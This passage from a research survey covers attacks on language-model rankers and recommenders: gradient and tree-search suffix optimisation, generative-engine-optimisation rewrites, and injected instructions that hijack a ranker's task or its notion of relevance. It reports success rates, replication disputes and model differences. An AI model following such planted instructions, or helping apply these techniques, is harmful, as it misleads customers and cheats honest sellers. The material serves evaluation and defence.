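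For Llama-3.1, H_max is about 11.76. If the entropy at one position is 1.18, about the same uncertainty as a choice among three equally likely words, the weight is 2 × (11.76 − 1.18) / 11.76 ≈ 1.80. If the entropy at another position is 5.88, equivalent to about 360 equally likely words, the weight is 1.00. The table compares two candidate tokens at these positions. Each token's losses are invented and are the same at both positions, so only the weight differs.

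| Candidate | L_tar | L_read | Combined loss, weight 1.80 | Combined loss, weight 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain word | 3.00 | 1.0 | 121.8 | 121.0 |
| Promotional word | 2.85 | 5.0 | 123.0 | 119.0 |

Where the model is confident, the plain word has the lower combined loss, at 121.8 against 123.0. Where the model is uncertain, the promotional word has the lower loss, at 119.0 against 121.0. Readability can decide the result, even though its weight never exceeds 2 and the target loss has a weight of 40, because swapping one token often changes the target loss only slightly. The readability loss can differ by several units between a likely and an unlikely word.

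The program draws a token at random with probability proportional to exp(−L(v)/τ), so tokens with lower loss are more likely to be chosen. A higher temperature τ gives worse candidates a better chance. The program repeats the shortlist and the exact test at the same position until the leading token recurs or the loss settles, then fixes that token and moves to the next position.

### RAF's own results

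Xing and colleagues compared RAF with StealthRank and GCG strings on STSData, using the same four models. They shuffled the list for every run and tested each product with ten random seeds. Each cell in the table gives RAF's mean rank, then StealthRank's.

| Model | Books | Cameras | Coffee machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.43 / 6.68 | 3.37 / 5.20 | 3.26 / 7.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.20 / 6.88 | 2.54 / 4.37 | 2.79 / 5.54 |
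| DeepSeek-7B | 5.33 / 5.90 | 3.82 / 6.10 | 2.36 / 5.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 4.13 / 4.70 | 4.03 / 4.96 | 3.57 / 4.34 |

RAF ranks its targets higher than StealthRank and the GCG strings do in all twelve cells. It is least effective on books, where the result for DeepSeek-7B, 5.33, is barely better than the 5.5 expected without an edit. Most of its gains are moderate. A typical target ends in third or fourth place, so RAF usually does not put its target first.

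The texts are fluent, with perplexity between 11 and 29 for RAF and between 40 and 96 for StealthRank, measured over the description and suffix together. StealthRank explicitly penalises banned words and RAF does not, but on average about 19% of RAF's texts contained one, compared with 24% of StealthRank's. In this test at least, RAF's readability loss avoided the listed words about as well as an explicit penalty.

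The ablation of RAF's two losses on Llama-3.1-8B gave a less obvious result:

| Losses in the exact test | Mean rank | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking and readability | 3.69 | 14.1 |
| Ranking only | 5.01 | 75.1 |
| Readability only | 5.81 | 13.1 |

Text optimised only for readability did not help the target, so RAF's gain does not come just from making descriptions longer. Text optimised only for ranking also did worse than text optimised for both, although removing the readability constraint should make a low ranking loss easier to reach. Xing and colleagues suggest that the search becomes unstable without the readability loss, because the shortlist changes greatly from one step to the next and the stopping rule takes much longer to satisfy. The ranking-only text may also fit the search prompts too closely and lose its effect in new list orders, while ordinary wording carries over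 better. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, since it reports the final test rank but not the loss each search reached.

Xing and colleagues found that RAF did better with a 10-token suffix than the other methods did with 30 tokens, and that longer suffixes generally did better still.

RAF's weighting can lead to what Xing and colleagues call the "fluent but ineffective" failure. If the description makes the next words highly predictable, entropy is low and the search favours readability at one position after another. For one camera, the suffix became a smooth list of possible uses that gave no new reason to rank the product higher. In the opposite failure, the ranking gradient dominates and different products receive nearly the same stock phrases.

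### Why StealthRank's scores differ between the papers

StealthRank nearly always puts its target at or near the top in its own paper, but gives almost no benefit in the RAF paper, which uses the same product catalogues and the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. The GCG strings also do worse in the RAF paper, though the drop is smaller for books and coffee machines.

| Category | StealthRank, own paper | StealthRank, RAF paper | GCG, StealthRank paper | GCG, RAF paper |
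|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 1.6 | 6.68 | 4.4 | 6.70 |
| Cameras | 1.0 | 5.20 | 2.7 | 6.83 |
| Coffee machines | 1.8 | 7.34 | 3.6 | 5.85 |

Across all four models and three categories, StealthRank's mean rank worsens from 1.9 to 5.7 and that of the GCG strings from 4.8 to 6.2. A flaw in how Xing and colleagues ran StealthRank could not explain the GCG strings' decline, so the tests probably differ in some way that affects both methods. Rivalry between groups is an unlikely cause, because Xiyang Hu is an author of both papers.

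Xing and colleagues attribute the change to item order. They write that earlier evaluations always put the target last in the list, which could favour it, and that they shuffled the list to remove this bias. But Tang and colleagues write that they put the target last only during the search and gave it a random position in the evaluation. Their printed examples support this, with the target second, fifth, fifth and ninth in lists of ten. Nimase and colleagues report that the released code of both methods shuffles the products during the search as well. This is consistent with Tang and colleagues' account if the code shuffles only the competitors and leaves the target last. On this evidence, a fixed last place in the evaluation does not explain the change well.

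The choice of which text to score may matter more. Tang and colleagues keep five versions of the suffix during the search and say they select the one with the best ranking outcome after each round. They don't make clear whether the reported rank comes from that outcome or from a new test. Their category averages are mostly multiples of a tenth for lists of ten and of an eighth for lists of eight, which suggests they scored each product once. Xing and colleagues averaged ten trials per product. They don't say which iteration of StealthRank they scored, although they had noticed that its best texts tend to come early.

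Selecting and scoring a text on the same trial can make even a useless one look strong. Suppose five suffixes have no effect and each gives the target a random rank from 1 to 10. The average rank is 5.5, but the best of the five has an expected rank of about 2.2, and the best of 20 would have one of about 1.1. Real rankings are less random, because a model tends to favour some products whatever order they are listed in, so the actual bias would be smaller. But selection has its largest effect when results vary a lot, and StealthRank's decoded texts vary greatly from one iteration to the next.

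The most direct evidence comes from Nimase and colleagues, who ran StealthRank's released pipeline unchanged on Llama-3.1-8B. When they scored the resulting texts with StealthRank's own evaluation script, the normalised rank gain on STSData was 0.43. This is close to the original paper's result, a move from 5.5 to 1.46 in a list of ten, which is a gain of about 0.45. Under a shared protocol with a different ranking prompt and ten shuffled orders, the same texts gained only 0.03, or about a quarter of a place. Across five datasets, the mean gain was 0.25 with StealthRank's script and 0.05 under the shared protocol. The published score is therefore reproducible, but it depends heavily on the test conditions.

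Nimase and colleagues did not separately test the several conditions that changed. The shared protocol words the customer's request and formats the products differently, and takes the median over ten orderings. It also uses Llama-3.1's own chat template, the markers that separate instructions from the user's message, while StealthRank's released code uses the older Llama-2 template for Llama-3.1. This mismatch probably doesn't explain the conflict between the two papers, because RAF's released code has it too. Correcting the template during the search also didn't make StealthRank stronger under the shared protocol, where the mean gain was 0.03 with the right template and 0.05 with the wrong one.

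RAF's advantage in its own paper may also depend on the test conditions. Its mean rank of 3.69 on Llama-3.1-8B is a gain of about 0.20 from a baseline of 5.5, but Nimase and colleagues measured a gain of only 0.02 on the same catalogues under their prompt.

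## Why do instructions hidden in an item change the ranking?

An injected instruction is a few plain sentences, added to an item's description, that tell the ranking model to prefer that item. Writing one requires no gradients or search, and the same sentences can go into any item. In *The Ranking Blind Spot*, Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested two such texts without tuning them to any model. With one, Llama-3.3-70B ranked the target passage first in 99.95% of lists of four passages.

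### Instructions and descriptions share one prompt

The operator's instructions and the item descriptions reach the model as one sequence of tokens. The operator can mark off each description with a heading or brackets, but these are tokens too, and nothing in how the model processes them prevents it from following a sentence in a description as a command.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares hidden instructions with *SQL injection*, in which an attacker types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never treats the user's input as a command. Language models have no equivalent, so if a recruiter asks a model to score CVs and one CV contains a hidden request for approval, the model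 may act on it. Delimiters, role labels and warnings in the prompt are useful, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that they don't create a hard security boundary. Training a model to favour the operator's instructions doesn't create one either, because it only makes the wrong response less likely.

Qian and colleagues distinguish two ways a ranker can fail. In *boundary confusion*, the model does not separate the passage from the instruction inside it. In *priority confusion*, the model receives two conflicting instructions and does not follow the operator's. Their experiments record only the model's final choice, so they can't show which failure occurred.

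In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied the internal workings of Llama-3, Qwen3, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. They gave each model a query and four web documents labelled A to D, and asked it to choose the best source. They then appended an instruction to one document and kept the cases in which the model's choice changed. They reran these prompts with the instruction, each time replacing one component's output with its output from the run without the instruction. If this made the original choice more probable, that component had carried part of the instruction's effect.

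The effect was concentrated in a few *attention heads* (parts of the network that copy information from some tokens to others) in the middle layers, and most other components made almost no difference. These heads copy the label of whichever option they attend to, so the injected text only has to redirect their attention. Sun and colleagues tested this on factual questions accompanied by a misleading passage. In Llama-3, restoring the main head's attention pattern raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 percentage points, and restoring its whole output raised it by 47. Heads in earlier layers attend to keywords in the misleading passage and change how the model represents each option, which redirects the later heads' attention.

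A small correction to those later heads reduced how often the models chose the injected document by 29 to 47 percentage points. The correction also changed 18% to 32% of their choices on clean prompts, so it was hard to remove the effect without disturbing ordinary selection. The experiments used multiple-choice answers, which resemble setwise ranking, so they don't show whether the same heads matter when a model writes out a whole list.

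### Replacing the task or redefining relevance

Qian and colleagues tested two texts that each attach a distinctive marker to the target passage. *Decision objective hijacking* tells the model to stop judging relevance and instead report which passage contains the marker. *Decision criteria hijacking* has the model still judge relevance, but redefines it so that the marked passage counts as the most relevant, whatever it contains.

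Suppose the $199 ColdBrew Master carries one of these texts and a customer asks for an affordable coffee machine. Under objective hijacking, the model no longer looks for an affordable machine. Under criteria hijacking, it still ranks machines for this customer but gives the marker more weight than the price.

Objective hijacking must specify the model's output, so the attacker needs to know whether the ranker outputs a single letter or a whole list. Qian and colleagues therefore call it a grey-box attack. Criteria hijacking leaves the answer format to the operator's prompt, so an attacker can use the same text for pairwise, setwise and listwise ranking.

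### The replication

Yin and colleagues repeated the experiments with more models, from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, plus the closed model GPT-4.1-mini. They used passages from the TREC Deep Learning tracks of 2019 and 2020, two web search test collections in which human assessors graded each passage's relevance. Each setwise or listwise trial had four passages with different grades, in random order. Each pairwise trial had two passages with different grades, and the team tested both orders.

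In each trial, the team added the instruction to a passage that the ranker had not chosen in a clean run, then ran the ranker again. Each combination of model, ranking method, attack and dataset had 4,096 trials.

The table shows success rates on the 2019 data with the instruction at the end of the passage.

| Model | Pairwise, objective | Pairwise, criteria | Setwise, objective | Setwise, criteria | Listwise, criteria |
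|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.9% | 75.3% | 75.5% | 36.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% | 73.0% | 70.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 8.0% | 87.2% | 83.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.0% | 98.2% | 88.9% | 96.7% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9% | 95.4% | 90.0% | 96.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.6% | 3.9% | 8.2% | 0.4% | 17.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.2% | 38.2% | 56.0% | 39.0% | 29.8% |
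| Gemma-3-12B | 95.5% | 91.6% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1% | 71.0% | 94.9% | 90.5% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 99.8% |

These results are close to the original ones. In pairwise and setwise ranking, the average difference was less than 6 percentage points in every condition. The results differ mainly for the smaller Qwen3 models. For example, the original study reported 62% for setwise criteria hijacking on Qwen3-8B, compared with 84% in the replication. Yin and colleagues suspect that differences in the computing environment are responsible, so the exact rates for these models may not be reliable.

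The table leaves out listwise objective hijacking because the original injected text contained an error that led to invalid answers. Yin and colleagues corrected the text after contacting the original team, but excluded the condition from further analyses because the text no longer matched the one used for pairs and sets. The corrected text succeeded in only 40% of trials on GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 99.8% for criteria hijacking. This fits the difference between the two methods, since a ranker that has to produce a complete order can more easily follow a new definition of relevance than a new task.

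### Model size and its exceptions

Model size has the largest effect on listwise criteria hijacking. In the Qwen3 family, the attack's success rate rises from 2% at 0.6 billion parameters to 18% at 1.7 billion, 38% at 8 billion and 97% at 14 billion. In Gemma-3, it rises from 17% to 99%.

This may reflect a lack of competence more than resistance to the attack. The attack only works if the model finds the marker among four passages, connects it with the new definition of relevance, and writes a valid order. A small model can fail at any of these steps. Gemma-3-1B has some of the lowest rates in the table, but it also ranks very badly without an attack. In a separate test, it scored an nDCG@10 of 0.23, compared with 0.51 for BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula.

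Objective hijacking gives the model a simpler task, at least with only two passages, because the model only has to name the passage with the marker. Qwen3-0.6B did this in 99.9% of trials, more often than any larger Qwen3 model.

This explanation doesn't account for some other results that break the pattern. In pairwise criteria hijacking, the success rate for Qwen3 drops from 75% at 0.6 billion parameters to 3% at 1.7 billion, then reaches 98% at 14 billion. In the same condition, the rate is lower for Gemma-3-27B (71%) than for Gemma-3-12B (92%). The number of parameters in use also seems to matter less than one might expect. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Attacks on it had an average success rate of 85%, close to the 84% for Qwen3-32B, which uses all its parameters.

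Qian and colleagues also found the opposite trend in a test with real web pages. For each of ten queries, they retrieved Google's top ten pages and added an instruction to the end of the page that the model had ranked last. Across eleven wordings of the ranking prompt, that page moved up by an average of 2.1 to 4.7 places on Llama-3-8B but only 0.8 to 2.3 on Llama-3-70B, and it moved further on the smaller model under every wording. The sample is tiny, and the averages for the larger model are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests that only eight queries counted. Even so, the trend in short passages may not hold for full web pages.

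### Position in the document and document length

On Qwen3-32B, pairwise criteria hijacking succeeded in 95% of trials with the instruction at the end of the passage and in 58% with it at the beginning. Qian and colleagues concluded that the attack works wherever the instruction is placed in the document, but their own results include this exception, which Yin and colleagues reproduced.

In pairwise ranking, it made little difference to most other models whether the instruction came at the beginning or the end. In setwise ranking, placing it at the end often worked better. Moving the instruction from the end to the beginning reduced the success rate of criteria hijacking from 71% to 48% on Qwen3-1.7B and from 37% to 17% on Qwen3-0.6B. For objective hijacking on Gemma-3-4B, the rate fell from 56% to 27%. Qwen3-30B-A3B was an exception, as its rate for setwise criteria hijacking rose from 84%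 with the instruction at the end to 96% with it at the beginning.

Yin and colleagues suggest that the instruction's position matters less in a pair of passages because there is less text to compete with it. They also mention *recency bias*, these models' tendency to give more weight to text near the end of the prompt. Recency bias alone doesn't explain the difference well, because the target passage can appear anywhere in a shuffled set, so its end is often far from the end of the prompt.

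Yin and colleagues added four specialised collections to study document length. The attacks succeeded most often on DBpedia, whose documents about people, places and other entities average 50 words. They succeeded more often on TREC-COVID, whose documents average 161 words, than on Touché-2020, a collection of arguments that average 292 words each. An injected instruction makes up a larger share of a short document, which may make it more prominent to the model.

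These collections also differ in subject and in how assessors graded relevance. SciFact, a fact-checking collection, has shorter documents (214 words) than Touché-2020 but lower success rates. Yin and colleagues point out that SciFact has only two relevance grades, so its candidate sets are less varied. But less variety would not obviously protect the ranker, since a choice between similar documents should be easier to change. Adding neutral text to the same documents would test the effect of length more directly.

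Success rates varied much less between collections than between models. A model's average success rate on the web search data had a correlation of 0.97 with its rate on the specialised collections.

### Why Flan-T5 resisted

As far as their developers have disclosed, the models in the table are *decoder-only*, meaning that each token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. Flan-T5, an older family from Google, is an *encoder-decoder*. Its encoder processes the whole prompt, letting each token draw on both earlier and later tokens, and its decoder writes the answer.

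The injected instructions had little effect on Flan-T5. Across pairwise and setwise ranking, both attacks and both positions, the average success rate was 3.2% for the 0.8-billion-parameter version and 3.3% for the 3-billion-parameter version. Under the same conditions, the average was 70% for Qwen3-0.6B and 56% for Qwen3-1.7B. Without an attack, the larger Flan-T5 has an nDCG@10 of 0.69, the same as Llama-3.1-8B, so poor ranking ability doesn't explain its resistance.

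In listwise ranking, however, Flan-T5 produced no valid answers, with or without an injection. Its 0% success rate there therefore doesn't measure its security, and is excluded from the averages of about 3%. Earlier researchers had to write special prompts to get ordered lists from T5 models.

Yin and colleagues propose that processing the text in both directions helps the encoder relate the instruction to its surroundings. T5's original training, which involved filling in missing spans of text, may also help it detect passages that don't fit. Alternatively, Flan-T5 may be worse at following unfamiliar instructions, including the operator's request for a list. The experiment can't separate these explanations because Flan-T5 is the only encoder-decoder family tested and was also trained on different data from the other models. A decoder-only model trained on the same data would be a better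 comparison.

### When every irrelevant document carries the instruction

Yin and colleagues then measured how much the attacks could degrade a full ranking. BM25 retrieved documents for each query, and a language model reranked the top 100 by choosing the best of four at a time. They added an instruction to every candidate with a relevance grade of zero and left the relevant documents unchanged.

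Averaged over 15 models, nDCG@10 fell from 0.66 to 0.29, a loss of 55%. This average includes both Flan-T5 models, which lost nothing, and Gemma-3-1B, which started with a low score. Without these three, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.23, a loss of 66%. Most of the other 12 models then ranked worse than BM25 alone.

| Model | No injection | Objective hijacking, end | Objective hijacking, beginning | Criteria hijacking, end | Criteria hijacking, beginning |
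|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Instructions at the end of a document lowered scores more for 14 of the 15 models, with an average difference of 0.11. Larger models' scores also tended to fall more. Better rankers start with higher scores, but this explains only part of the larger drop, because Llama-3.3-70B also ended with a lower score than Qwen3-1.7B. Averaged over the four attack conditions, Llama-3.3-70B's score fell by 80% and Qwen3-1.7B's by 52%.

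These losses are so large because all the irrelevant documents together push the relevant ones down. When a relevant document is compared with three others, some of them probably carry the instruction, and the model tends to choose one of those. The relevant document therefore loses repeatedly and never gets near the top. The injected documents also compete with one another, so none is guaranteed first place.

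One seller who edits one item can do much less damage to the list. Suppose that ten equally relevant products fill the top ten places and an irrelevant product with an injected instruction jumps to first. Nine of the relevant products remain, each one place lower, and nDCG@10 falls only from 1 to about 0.78, even though the seller has gained the best possible position. The experiment measures what would happen if every irrelevant product carried an injected instruction and no relevant one did. Yin and colleagues call this setting unrealistic, since an attacker would have to know which candidates are irrelevant and be able to edit all of them.

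The same team later tested the seller's situation in *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They had Qwen3-8B rerank ten Amazon product listings for each query, then added a criteria-hijacking instruction to the product in tenth place. With the list of candidates kept fixed, that product rose to an average rank of 3.8, a normalised rank gain of about 0.68. This is a large gain for a model that put the target first in only 38% of the earlier listwise trials.

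The gain shrank when the edited listing had to pass through retrieval again. Only 59% of the edited products were still among the ten that reached the ranker. In the last step, the model recommends three of the top five products, and the edited product was one of those three in about 15% of cases, compared with 44% when the list was fixed. Yin and colleagues attribute the loss to the instruction's wording, which is unrelated to the query and dilutes the words that made the listing match it, so the product is less likely to be retrieved.

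### Are more capable models more vulnerable?

Qian and colleagues concluded that stronger models are more vulnerable, and Yin and colleagues confirmed this as a general tendency. The evidence comes mainly from two open families, Qwen3 and Gemma-3, along with Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini. Qian and colleagues name GPT-4.1 in their introduction and GPT-4 in their conclusion, but their results are for GPT-4.1-mini, the smaller version. Many of the rates for the larger models are above 95%, which leaves little room to measure any further increase.

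Within these families, larger models are also better at following instructions. Developers can also train a model to ignore instructions in documents, which could reverse the trend. Tests on later models suggest that the developer matters at least as much as the model's capability.

Paeng (2026), in *The Injection Paradox*, gave seven models 40 Korean documents about wireless earbuds and asked for recommendations. Four documents described a product from Edifier, a little-known brand, and Paeng added a prompt injection to one of them. The table shows how often each model put the product in its top two recommendations, over 50 or 100 trials per condition. In the last column, the document was also about three times as long.

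| Model | No injection | Injection | Injection and longer document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 40% | 52% |
| GPT-5-nano | 32% | not reported | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 44% | not reported | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24% | not reported | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 12% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 8% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 8% | 14% |

The product gained on all four GPT models and lost on the two larger Claude models. For the GPT-5 models, Paeng did not report a condition with a longer document and no injection, so part of the gain may come from the additional product information. Length can't explain the loss on Claude, because the product's rate rose slightly on both Opus and Sonnet when Paeng replaced the document with two genuine reviews of about the same total length as the expanded version.

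The injection also reduced recommendations of the Edifier product more than removing the document did. When Paeng replaced the edited document with a review of another brand, Opus still recommended the product in 28% of trials. With the injected document, the rate was 8%, and it fell to zero when Paeng also added more text and persuasive claims. The other three Edifier documents were unchanged throughout. An injection in a document about Apple's earbuds had no clear effect on Edifier's rate, so the models did not seem to distrust the whole collection. Paeng attributes this to the model penalising the brand named in the suspicious document, but the experiments don't establish the mechanism.

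In another version of the test, Opus had to state for each document whether it contained an injection. It identified the injection in every trial, and in 96% it wrote that it would disregard the manipulation and judge the products on their merits. Yet it recommended the Edifier product in only 4%. An instruction can thus affect the ranking even when the model recognises it as illegitimate, in this case to the seller's disadvantage. Paeng points out that someone could use this against a competitor by placing an injection in a document about its product.

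Paeng attributes the difference between the two families to safety training. But OpenAI also trains its models for safety, and neither company has published enough detail about its methods to identify the cause. The test covers one product category in one language, and the results for other brands were less consistent. With the full set of changes, Apple's rate on Opus fell from 76% to 42%. Samsung's fell from 34% to 20%, but that drop could be due to chance.

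A model's capability seems to determine whether it can act on an injected instruction, while its training influences how it responds to one. Susceptibility also does not always rise with capability. In the grading experiments in *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini was highly susceptible to injections that had negligible effects on most frontier models. However, those models graded papers instead of comparing competing items, and GPT-5.4's response in the earbud test shows that a newer model can still promote a product whose document contains an injection.

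## What can be done without access to the model's weights?

Qian and colleagues wrote their injected instructions once and used them unchanged. A seller who can see the rankings can also work by trial and error, checking where the product ranks with each draft and improving the best drafts. Pfrommer and colleagues automated this with tree search. Simpler methods have a language model write the text once, with no information about the ranker.

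### Tree search

The search needs a number for comparing drafts. In a list of n products, Pfrommer and colleagues give the product that the reply names first a score of n, the next one n − 1, and so on. A product missing from the reply scores 0. If S(a) is the target's score after the attacker adds text a to its page, the aim is

maximise over a in A: E[S(a)]

E is the average over random page orders and replies, and A is the set of permitted additions, such as those below a certain length or perplexity. Unlike the GCG loss, this score rises with every place the page gains in the ranking.

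The procedure comes from a 2023 jailbreak method by Anay Mehrotra and colleagues, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). The jailbreak version needs another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful and on topic. For rankings, a program can simply read off the target's place. Each round has three steps:

1. An attacker model receives each surviving draft, along with its score and the earlier drafts that led to it. It reasons about what might work better and writes b new versions.
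2. The ranker answers the query m times with each new version in place, and the program averages the target's scores. If an average exceeds n − δ, the search stops and returns that version.
3. Otherwise, the program keeps the w best versions and discards the rest.

Pfrommer and colleagues set m to 2 and δ to 1. Suppose a seller uses these settings, with b = 2 and w = 2, to promote the ColdBrew Master among the ten coffee machines. Rank r then scores 11 − r, and the search stops when the average score is above 9. The ranks in this table are invented.

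| Round | Draft | Developed from | Ranks in two replies | Average score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | – | 9, 7 | 3.0 | Kept |
| 1 | B | – | 5, 4 | 6.5 | Kept |
| 2 | C | A | 6, 6 | 5.0 | Discarded |
| 2 | D | A | 3, 2 | 8.5 | Kept |
| 2 | E | B | 6, 5 | 5.5 | Discarded |
| 2 | F | B | 4, 3 | 7.5 | Kept |
| 3 | G | D | 2, 1 | 9.5 | Returned |

The winning text, G, descends from A, the weaker of the two opening drafts. A search that kept only one draft per round would have discarded A and never reached G. Keeping more drafts per round gives weak ones more chances to improve but requires more rankings.

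Two replies are a noisy measure, so draft G's score may be due to lucky orders. Nimase and colleagues also scored each draft over two random orders, with Llama-3.1-8B as both attacker and ranker. Their search reached first place for 61% of targets, but only 32% had a median rank of first over ten orders. The 32% gives each dataset equal weight, which may explain part of the gap. The search scored only 37 drafts per target on average and never more than 72, whereas GCG can test 512 in a single round.

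Tree search works without the model's weights, but it requires a ranker that accepts test lists. In these experiments, the researchers also supplied the rival pages and the ranking prompt. A seller on a live marketplace would probably have to publish each draft and wait for the service to pick it up, so testing even 37 drafts would be slow.

### Brand, page and position in RAGDOLL

Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on RAGDOLL, their collection of 1,147 manufacturers' web pages in 50 product categories, from shampoo to lawn mowers. The experiments used one page from each of eight brands per category. GPT-3.5 Turbo extracted the product text from each page, and a program cut it to 1,000 characters.

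They first measured what affects the rankings of unedited pages. A model may put a Samsung tablet first because of its brand, the text of its page or the page's position in the prompt. To separate these factors, the team had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each page for each of the other seven products, changing only the names. They then had the models rank many random pairings of name and page in random orders. For each factor they calculated an *F-statistic*, the variation in scores between groups (between brands, for example) divided by the variation within groups. A value near 1 means the factor makes no meaningful difference.

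The product's name strongly influenced GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, while the page had little influence on GPT-4 Turbo. There were exceptions, and the balance varied between categories. In GPT-4 Turbo's tablet rankings, Samsung's product did well with every page except the CHUWI tablet's, and that page lowered the rank of nearly every product paired with it. Position affected all the models and was the strongest influence on Mixtral 8x22B, whose median F-statistic for position was about 127.

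The team then used tree search to try to raise the lowest-ranked product in each category. With eight products, a target can rise at most seven places.

| Ranker | Mean places gained | Share of the distance to first place |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.38 | 58% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 4.13 | 76% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.02 | 96% |

Ordinary pages had little effect on GPT-4 Turbo's rankings, yet the added text raised its targets by five places. A low F-statistic for the page therefore does not mean that a model will resist such text. It means that swapping one manufacturer's page for another changed the rankings little, and none of those pages contained text addressed to the model.

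The printed examples of successful texts combine commands to list the product first with superlatives and criticism of rivals, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributes. The form of the text probably matters a lot. A gain of five places out of seven is a normalised rank gain of 0.71. Nimase and colleagues measured 0.18 for tree search on Llama-3.1-8B, where the attacker model had to write ordinary product copy and many targets already ranked well. Pfrommer and colleagues also tested the texts written for GPT-4 Turbo on a search model from Perplexity, where the texts had a smaller effect.

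### Writing without feedback

The simplest black-box method, which Nimase and colleagues call *Zero-Shot*, prompts a language model once for a persuasive suffix and adds it to the description. Its average gain was 0.05, compared with 0.18 for their tree search. Both methods used the same attacker model, so the difference shows how much the ranker's feedback adds. Using a stronger model did not make up for the missing feedback, since suffixes by GPT-4o-mini gained no more than those by the eight-billion-parameter Llama.

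Rewriting changes the whole description instead of adding to it. In the paper that introduced generative engine optimisation, Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues proposed having a language model add statistics, quotations or citations, adopt a more authoritative tone, use more unusual words, or make the text more fluent, simpler or more technical. These rewrites don't involve querying the ranker, and the same instructions can be used for any page.

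Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested these styles on about 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents in *C-SEO Bench*. They added two methods of their own. *Content improvement* combines the other styles in one rewrite, and *LLM guidance* puts a structured summary for language models at the top of the page. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the new versions. In the product tests, the ranker received about ten descriptions and recommended the best five. In the question-answering tests, it wrote an answer with citations, and they measured how much earlier it cited the edited page.

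The table shows the average number of places gained. The last row shows the result of moving the page to the top of the prompt without changing its text.

| Change | Retail products, GPT-4o-mini | Web questions, GPT-4o-mini | Retail products, Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | −0.07 | −0.53 | −0.82 |
| Quotations | +0.06 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| Citations | −0.01 | +0.03 | −0.49 |
| Authoritative tone | +0.11 | −0.04 | −0.53 |
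| Content improvement | +0.18 | +0.02 | −0.29 |
| LLM guidance | +0.36 | +0.10 | −0.32 |
| First position in the prompt | +2.77 | +0.87 | +1.61 |

Rewriting produced only three statistically significant gains, all on GPT-4o-mini. Content improvement helped retail products, and LLM guidance helped retail products and video games. The best result was still modest, as LLM guidance moved 26% of retail products up the ranking, moved 13% down and left 61% in place. No method produced a significant gain in question answering or on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

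The last row shows that the measure can register a large gain, so these small numbers aren't due to an inability to do so. It also suggests that a seller gains more from ranking well in the retriever, which often determines the order of items in the prompt, than from restyling the text.

On Claude 3.5 Haiku, all ten rewrites lowered the rankings of retail products, even the one that only polished the grammar. The cause may be something the rewrites share, such as GPT-4o-mini's writing style. The significance test covered only gains, so it doesn't show whether these losses are larger than expected by chance.

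Aggarwal and colleagues had reported much better results, but they mainly counted how many words of the answer concerned the edited page. Puerto and colleagues point out that a page can get more words without being cited earlier in the answer. Nimase and colleagues did measure rank, and found that adding quotations, citations and statistics to descriptions moved products up the ranking on all four language models they tested. Their descriptions were mostly much shorter, so a rewrite added proportionally more text, and their rankers ordered the whole list instead of picking five items. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

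Newer rewriters do not rely on fixed styles. According to *Humanity's Last Choice* (2026), AutoGEO uses learned rules about an engine's preferences to guide or train a rewriter, and AgenticGEO evolves strategies that it can reuse on other pages.

### When competitors rewrite too

These tests edit one page and leave its rivals unchanged, but a method that works will soon have many users. Puerto and colleagues therefore increased the number of pages using the same method from one in ten to all ten. For both LLM guidance and content improvement, the average gain per page using the method shrank steadily and approached zero when every page used it.

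When all ten sellers adopt a method, their average gain must be zero, however good the method is, because the ranks have a fixed total. If k of the ten adopt it and gain g places on average, the others lose an average of kg/(10 − k) places each. When a single adopter gains 0.36 places, each rival loses only 0.04 on average. When nine sellers adopt and gain 0.05 places each, the tenth loses 0.45.

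The benefit of adopting a method can therefore almost disappear while sellers who refuse it lose more. Sellers then have a reason to keep rewriting even when they gain nothing as a group, and to look for a method their rivals don't yet have.

### CORE

*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduced CORE, which appends one of three kinds of text to the target's description.

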